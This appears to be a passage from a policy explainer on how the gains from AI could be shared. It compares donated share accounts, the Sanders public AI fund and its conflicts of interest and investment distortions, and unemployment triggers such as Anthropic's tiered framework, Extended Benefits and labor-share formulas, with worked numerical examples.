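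The investor Brad Gerstner, who campaigned for Trump Accounts, wants private donors to fill them. Bennett (2026) reports in *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts as investor Brad Gerstner predicts $100B* that Gerstner expected more than $100 billion in private commitments within 12 months. Divided equally among about 72 million children, $100 billion would provide a one-time contribution of nearly $1,400 each.

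Musk has promised every American under 18 one SpaceX share in 2027. The gift would cost about $10.7 billion at the October price of $147.96, according to *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?* (Brady, 2026). The price had already fallen by about a tenth, from $165 in early July. If SpaceX tripled in value from the October price, each child's share would be worth about $444.

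A Treasury rule of September 30 requires children to keep donated shares for at least five years, even if the company runs into trouble. Donors also decide who benefits. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, has promised shares to more than two million children, with extra emphasis on those near her home in central Texas, where SpaceX has faced lawsuits and protests. Taxpayers cover part of the cost, because donors can deduct the full market value of the shares without paying capital gains tax. A donor in the top federal income tax bracket with enough taxable income could save up to $35 for every $100 given.

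These accounts don't help an adult who loses a job. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes similar accounts that would give adults a stake in technology shares. Axios reports that Anthropic has supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts" that would give priority to people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

Garman's supershares fall between a state fund and private accounts, because a public fund would hold the assets but citizens would own the claims on them. Citizens would be in a stronger position than under Sanders's bill, because Congress could stop a payment from the Sanders fund simply by not passing an appropriation, but would have to pass a law to take back claims that citizens already owned. Mongolia's experience suggests that the state should also be barred from buying the claims back before an election.

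Gifts of this kind are still far too small to replace wages. Diamandis (2026) calculates in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* that Musk's gift and Anthropic's public benefit fund together equal roughly two days of US pay.

### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that owned shares in AI companies would lose money whenever its own safety rules lowered the shares' value. When news of the 5 percent plan broke in July, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. Axios observed that a stake would give the government a vested interest in that decision. Zuckerman also argues that a fund might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

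A large fund creates a much stronger lobby against regulation than a small one, and that lobby would include nearly every voter. If a new safety rule cut the value of all AI companies by 10 percent, a fund that paid $1,029 a person would have $103 less per person to pay out. With the 5 percent stake in three developers, the loss would be $3 a person, which few voters would notice.

Sanders wants the state to own half so that it can stop companies from doing harm. The commission's representatives could vote against releasing a dangerous model or replacing thousands of workers. Non-voting shares would remove that power but leave the state's financial interest, which would make the conflict worse in one respect. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) also defend public stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, arguing that critics overlook their "civic dividends".

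In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that Sanders's plan would give the government major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. The Act forbids the commission to use the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, but it cannot stop a later Congress from using other money. A Congress whose voters received yearly payments from the industry would be under pressure to rescue the companies.

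Owning half of every competitor could also weaken competition, because the fund would earn more if none of them cut prices. The Act bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals, but its representatives would sit on every company's board and know that a price war would reduce payments to citizens.

### Putting too much in one industry

A fund that held only AI companies could lose half its value in a year, possibly the same year that many recipients lost their jobs in an AI crash. Americans with pensions in index funds already bear part of this risk. According to Zuckerman, the seven largest technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500's value in August 2026, up from just over a fifth in 2022.

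The risk that AI shares lose value is easier to accept when the fund gets them for free, since half of a shrinking industry is still worth something. But it would be dangerous to promise payments as if that value were secure. A fund could also exchange some of its AI shares for a broad portfolio, as OpenAI's proposal would allow, which would make payments steadier but less closely tied to AI. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are too different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds for the same model to work.

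### What would happen to investment?

An unexpected, one-time tax on existing shares would not discourage new projects, because the owners could no longer avoid it. But under the Sanders tax, a company would owe new shares every time it issued more, including the shares it gives employees.

Suppose the state owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and private owners hold the other $50 billion. The company wants to raise $10 billion from new investors for a data center that would add $15 billion to its value. The company would then be worth $115 billion, and the state would still own half, or $57.5 billion. The new investors would need shares worth $10 billion, which would leave the original private owners with $47.5 billion. They would reject the project because they would lose $2.5 billion, even though it would be worth 50 percent more than it cost. The original owners would gain from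 a project funded by selling shares only if it added more than twice its cost to the company's value.

Borrowing would avoid the problem. If the company borrowed the $10 billion, the project would add $5 billion after repaying the debt, and the state and the private owners would each gain $2.5 billion. The Act would therefore push AI companies toward debt, which already worries regulators. The Act would affect loss-making developers most, because they rely on selling shares. The state could remove the distortion by paying the market price for its matching shares, but then it would need money to buy them.

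Investors in young companies would also anticipate the tax. The state would take half of every success and contribute nothing to the failures, so investors could lose money overall, as in the earlier example of ten startups. A cash-flow tax with refunds for losses would avoid this.

### How companies could escape

The $200 million threshold gives companies a reason to stay small. A company with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of its shares. If investors valued the larger company at 20 times its sales, the extra $2 million in sales would cost its owners about $2 billion. The Act counts companies under common control as one, so owners could not avoid the threshold by splitting the business in two, but they could limit sales or sell part of the business to someone else.

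A technology company could also limit what the fund receives by having its AI division sign a contract to supply the rest of the business at cost for twenty years, then separating the two. Most of the AI's value would stay with the advertising or software business, which the private shareholders would own in full. The state's representatives would join the AI company's board only after it had signed the contract.

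To stop companies from moving abroad, the Act would treat a foreign company that takes over an American AI business as American for tax purposes if the old shareholders still own most of it, or if Americans still run it and it does much of its business in the United States. According to a bill summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, anyone who buys more than $25 million of AI products or services would have to report the purchase to the tax authorities. A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent of its shares instead of 50. Because these rules target existing companies that leave, founders who start a company in another country might avoid the tax, although the Act applies to "any corporation or partnership" without specifying that it must be American. If the Act did apply to foreign companies, the United States would have to force them to issue shares under their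 own countries' laws.

The Act would also face a challenge in court. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide a direct tax on property among the states by population, which is probably why the bill calls its levy an excise tax on AI activity. The owners could argue that taking half of a company is really a property tax, or a seizure for which the government must pay them. A yearly levy like Altman's would be smaller, but it would also tax the value of what people own.

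## Should payments respond to job losses rather than output?

A fund that owned AI shares would pay citizens more when AI companies prospered, whether or not anyone had lost work. Unemployment insurance instead pays out most when jobs are scarce. Some proposals would apply that principle to AI through a trigger, which starts or increases payments without a new vote when a statistic crosses a set threshold.

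The same money would provide larger payments if it went only to unemployed people. One percent of US output is about $900 per resident, or about $42,000 for each of the roughly 7.3 million people who were unemployed in mid-2026. But a trigger based on job losses helps only if the statistic it uses changes when people are in trouble, and it doesn't by itself give anyone a share of growing output.

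### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's June 2026 framework matches policies to the unemployment rate, the share of the labor force that has no work and is looking for it. The rate was 4.3 percent at the time, according to Fortune (2026).

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Capital accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff |
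| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments to people who have used them up, rules that slow the pace of displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, and possibly a basic income or a public fund |

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because people understand it, officials measure it regularly, and it directly reflects the health of the labor market. *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that if growth and unemployment accelerate together, high unemployment is the strongest single sign that much of society is missing out on the growth. The company also wants governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income, because people can keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse. It sets no thresholds for these signals.

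Some measures need to start before a trigger is reached. A capital account earning 7 percent a year turns $1,000 into about $1,970 in ten years but only $1,070 in one, so Anthropic would open the accounts while unemployment is still low. In Tier 3, Anthropic would stop paying long-term claimants in proportion to their old wages and move everyone toward a common minimum.

Anthropic discusses new tax bases only in Tier 3. The US unemployment rate reached 14.8 percent in April 2020 and about 25 percent in the 1930s. If Congress followed the tiers literally, AI companies could earn large profits for years before a new tax applied to them. But the capital accounts could hold shares in AI companies from the start.

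### Thresholds for disruption that AI causes

Under OpenAI's April 2026 proposal, governments would first make sure that existing programs, such as unemployment insurance and food aid, work at scale. They would then define extra support in advance, such as cash, training and wage insurance, and expand it automatically when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* does not specify which statistic would trigger the expansion or at what level. It also lists a Public Wealth Fund and higher taxes on capital, so the trigger would add to a share of output rather than replace it.

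If payments depend on job losses from AI, someone has to decide which losses AI caused. The pandemic's effect on jobs was clear, but Anthropic warns in its labor market research that AI's effect might be less so. Suppose a call center cuts 500 jobs after installing a chatbot, losing a large client and moving some work abroad. A laid-off worker could not prove which of the three was responsible.

The United States tied aid to the cause of job loss in Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* blames the program's shortcomings on its restrictive eligibility rules and warns of the same risk in OpenAI's plan to help workers hit by "industry-specific displacement". Economic Policy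 Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* instead recommends strengthening unemployment insurance for people who lose a job for any reason, partly because Congress would need to keep renewing an AI-only program.

Officials could instead base payments on changes across whole occupations. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces a grant to the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, to prototype "livelihood insurance" that would pay out after broad changes in an occupation. If the number of translators fell by 30 percent, for example, every translator could qualify without proving anything. The scheme would also pay some people who had left for other reasons, and it would need detailed, current job statistics. Another grant funds a commission that will link indicators of disruption to policy plans. Both projects will report in 2027.

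### Why Extended Benefits fire late

The United States already has an automatic trigger for job losses. Unemployed workers in most states can draw benefits for up to 26 weeks, and since 1970 the Extended Benefits program has added 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is high. The program must switch on in a state when both of these conditions hold:

- The insured unemployment rate, the number of people drawing regular benefits divided by the number of insured jobs, averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks.
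- That average is at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

The insured unemployment rate excludes people who never qualified for benefits or have used them up. In mid-2009 it was about 5 percent nationally, when the ordinary unemployment rate was above 9 percent. Suppose a state has 1 million insured jobs and 60,000 people on regular benefits. If 20,000 of them reach the end of their 26 weeks without finding work, and nobody else loses a job, the insured rate falls from 6 to 4 percent. That is below the threshold for extended benefits, just as those 20,000 people need them.

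States may add a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, which must average at least 6.5 percent over three months and be at least 10 percent above its level a year or two earlier. Many didn't add it until 2009, when Congress temporarily covered the half of the program's cost that states normally pay. Some states also offer far fewer than 26 weeks of regular benefits, which lowers the number of claimants and makes the insured unemployment rate less likely to reach 5 percent.

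Extended benefits depend on a state's unemployment rate being higher than in earlier years, and this comparison is their most serious flaw when the labor market changes lastingly. If AI pushed a state's unemployment rate from 4 to 9 percent and it stayed there, the benefits would end after about two years because the rate would no longer be higher than before. Congress ran into this problem after the 2008 financial crisis and temporarily let states include a third earlier year in the comparison.

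Congress also created a separate emergency program in 2008, one of three programs for the unemployed that *Unemployment Insurance* (Whittaker and Isaacs, 2016) describes. Congress had to renew it repeatedly, and when it lapsed at the end of 2013, about 1.3 million people lost their benefits at once, with unemployment still at 6.7 percent.

Longer benefits might discourage people from looking for work. Anthropic cites research that this effect was small in the Great Recession and the pandemic, and that the benefits helped families keep up essential spending. Jobs were scarce in both periods, so the research is weaker evidence about a trigger that would extend benefits in a healthier job market. Old computer systems are another obstacle. Many states took months to implement emergency extensions during the pandemic, so payments could arrive late even if the trigger activated on time.

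### Proposals for better triggers

Senator Bennet's office (2024) proposed faster and more precise triggers, several tiers of extra weeks of benefits, and full federal funding. A version of the plan became the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025). According to a summary from Bennet's office (2025), it would have counted people on extended benefits in the insured unemployment rate, which would keep the 20,000 people who drop out of the statistic from being left out.

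In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced a similar bill as a safeguard against AI job losses. Unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The extra weeks would not depend on proof that AI was to blame. The bill is one of a series of recent bills on AI and jobs, many of which would fund training (CBS News, 2026, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*).

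The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require states to pay at least 75 percent of a worker's earnings in the best recent quarter, up to a cap of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would get $750. Someone who had earned $2,000 a week could be limited to $867 in a state with an average weekly wage of $1,300. The trigger would extend these benefits but not increase them, so their weekly amount would stay the same if AI doubled output.

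### When output doubles and unemployment barely moves

In outcome A of the invented economy described earlier, a few AI companies keep the gains, output doubles and total wages fall by a third. This can happen with almost no rise in unemployment, as the table illustrates for 1,000 adults. A quarter of their jobs disappear, and average pay falls by 11 percent. Nearly everyone who loses a job retires early, goes back to school or stops looking for work.

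| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 600 | 450 |
| Looking for work | 27 | 25 |
| Outside the labor force | 373 | 525 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Adults with a job | 60% | 45% |
| Total wages | 60 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 200 |

If GDP doubled from 100 to 200 while unemployment stayed in Anthropic's first tier and far below the 8.5 percent in Wyden's bill, a payment set at 10 percent of GDP would double from 10 to 20.

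Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which draws on the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, finds that unemployment stays within its historical range even when AI roughly doubles the normal rate of growth. In the scenario of substantial change, capital income rises far more than wages, so much income could move to owners of capital before unemployment rose enough to trigger payments.

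People who give up looking for work also lose eligibility for unemployment benefits. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (November 2026) proposed that states require at least five job-search activities a week from most claimants. An accountant who moved from a $90,000 job to one paying $40,000 would get no unemployment benefits either. Wage insurance would typically cover half of that loss, up to a limit and for a fixed time. However, Anthropic reports that evidence on wage insurance from Canada and Germany is less encouraging than evidence from the United States. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, concludes that sweeping job losses would require other policies.

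The share of adults with jobs is a better trigger in this case because it falls from 60 to 45 percent. It also falls as a population ages, so the rate among people aged 25 to 54 would work better in a law. But that rate would not change if people kept their jobs at lower pay.

### When a recession has nothing to do with AI

US unemployment doubled from 5 percent in late 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI. A 10 percent threshold would have triggered extra support, which the unemployed needed, but it would have been a mistake as a way of sharing gains from AI because there were none. Federal corporate tax receipts fell by more than half between fiscal 2008 and 2009, so a payment funded by profits would have lost most of its money just as the number of people who needed it doubled.

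During the pandemic, unemployment passed every level recorded since the 1930s, then fell below 7 percent before the end of 2020. Anthropic regards a temporary shock and a lasting restructuring as different problems, but policymakers can't distinguish them from one month's unemployment rate. Congress could require unemployment to average at least 10 percent over a full year before starting anything permanent. That rule would have been triggered in 1982–83 but not in 2009–10 or 2020–21. It would also make people wait months longer for help if AI had eliminated their jobs.

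A law could instead require high unemployment and record output together, the combination that Anthropic considers most telling. Output was well below its peak in 2009 and in the spring of 2020, so the test would not have triggered payments in either recession. But it would also deny payments to workers displaced by AI if a crash in AI investment then pulled output down.

### The labor share as a trigger

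In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba suggest that tax rates or dividend formulas could respond to changes in labor's share of income, to worker displacement or to extraordinary returns. Their program at the OpenAI Foundation will spend an initial $250 million on economic research and support for workers.

The labor share works well as a trigger in both cases above. It falls from 60 to 20 percent when output doubles and people leave the labor force. In an ordinary recession it often rises at first, because profits usually drop faster than wages, so the trigger would stay off.

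A law that raised payments when labor's share fell below 50 percent would have increased them based on the whole-economy figure for the third quarter of 2026 (49.6 percent), but not based on the figure for nonfarm businesses (52.7 percent). The first whole-economy estimate comes out about eight weeks after the quarter ends. Statisticians then revise it for years as better wage and tax records arrive, and an upward revision of half a point would put the share back above 50 percent.

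AI probably explains little of the decline so far. The trigger could also fire because a company moved patents into the country or because replacing worn-out chips took a larger share of income, even while total wages were growing.

A sliding formula avoids the threshold:

payment as a share of output = c × (60% − labor share)

If lawmakers set c at one half and labor's share is 49.6 percent, the payment is 5.2 percent of output, or about $4,680 for each US resident. A half-point revision to labor's share would change that by $225 instead of switching the whole payment on or off. In outcome A, where labor's share is 20 percent, the payment would be 40 out of an output of 200, and wages and payments together would rise from 60 to 80. If c were 1, wages and payments would always add up to 60 percent of output, so citizens would share fully in growth however far wages fell.

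### Pairing need with a base that follows output

Employers fund regular unemployment benefits through taxes on payroll, which shrinks when machines replace workers. If each of the 150 people who lost jobs in the example received 75 percent of the old average wage, the total cost would be 11.25. Covering it would take a 28 percent tax on the remaining wages or a 7 percent tax on capital income.

A government could therefore tie the money available to a base that follows output, and use a trigger to determine how much of it goes to people who have lost work. A 10 percent levy on capital income would raise 16 in outcome A, if owners did not respond by investing less. The table shows what a displaced worker would get under three ways of dividing that money.

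| Division of the 16 | Payment to a displaced worker, as a share of old average pay |
|---|---|
| Equally among all 1,000 adults | 16% |
| Half equally, half among the 550 adults without a job | 23% |
| Half equally, half among the 150 who lost jobs | 61% |

Paying only displaced workers gives them the most money, but it requires identifying them, which Trade Adjustment Assistance had trouble doing. Paying everyone without a job requires only proof that they have no job, but it spreads the money over retired people and students and pays people less if they take work. Anthropic describes the same choice between broad payments, which are simple but imprecise, and payments tied to displacement, which are harder to administer.

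If payments to displaced workers began only when the trigger was met, the levy could start earlier and build a reserve. The reserve would matter most in a recession, when profits fall and more people need help. But Alaska's legislators have repeatedly spent dividend money on other services, and few people would defend a reserve that paid nobody while jobs were plentiful. Paying out the equally shared half every year from the start would give every adult a reason to protect the reserve.
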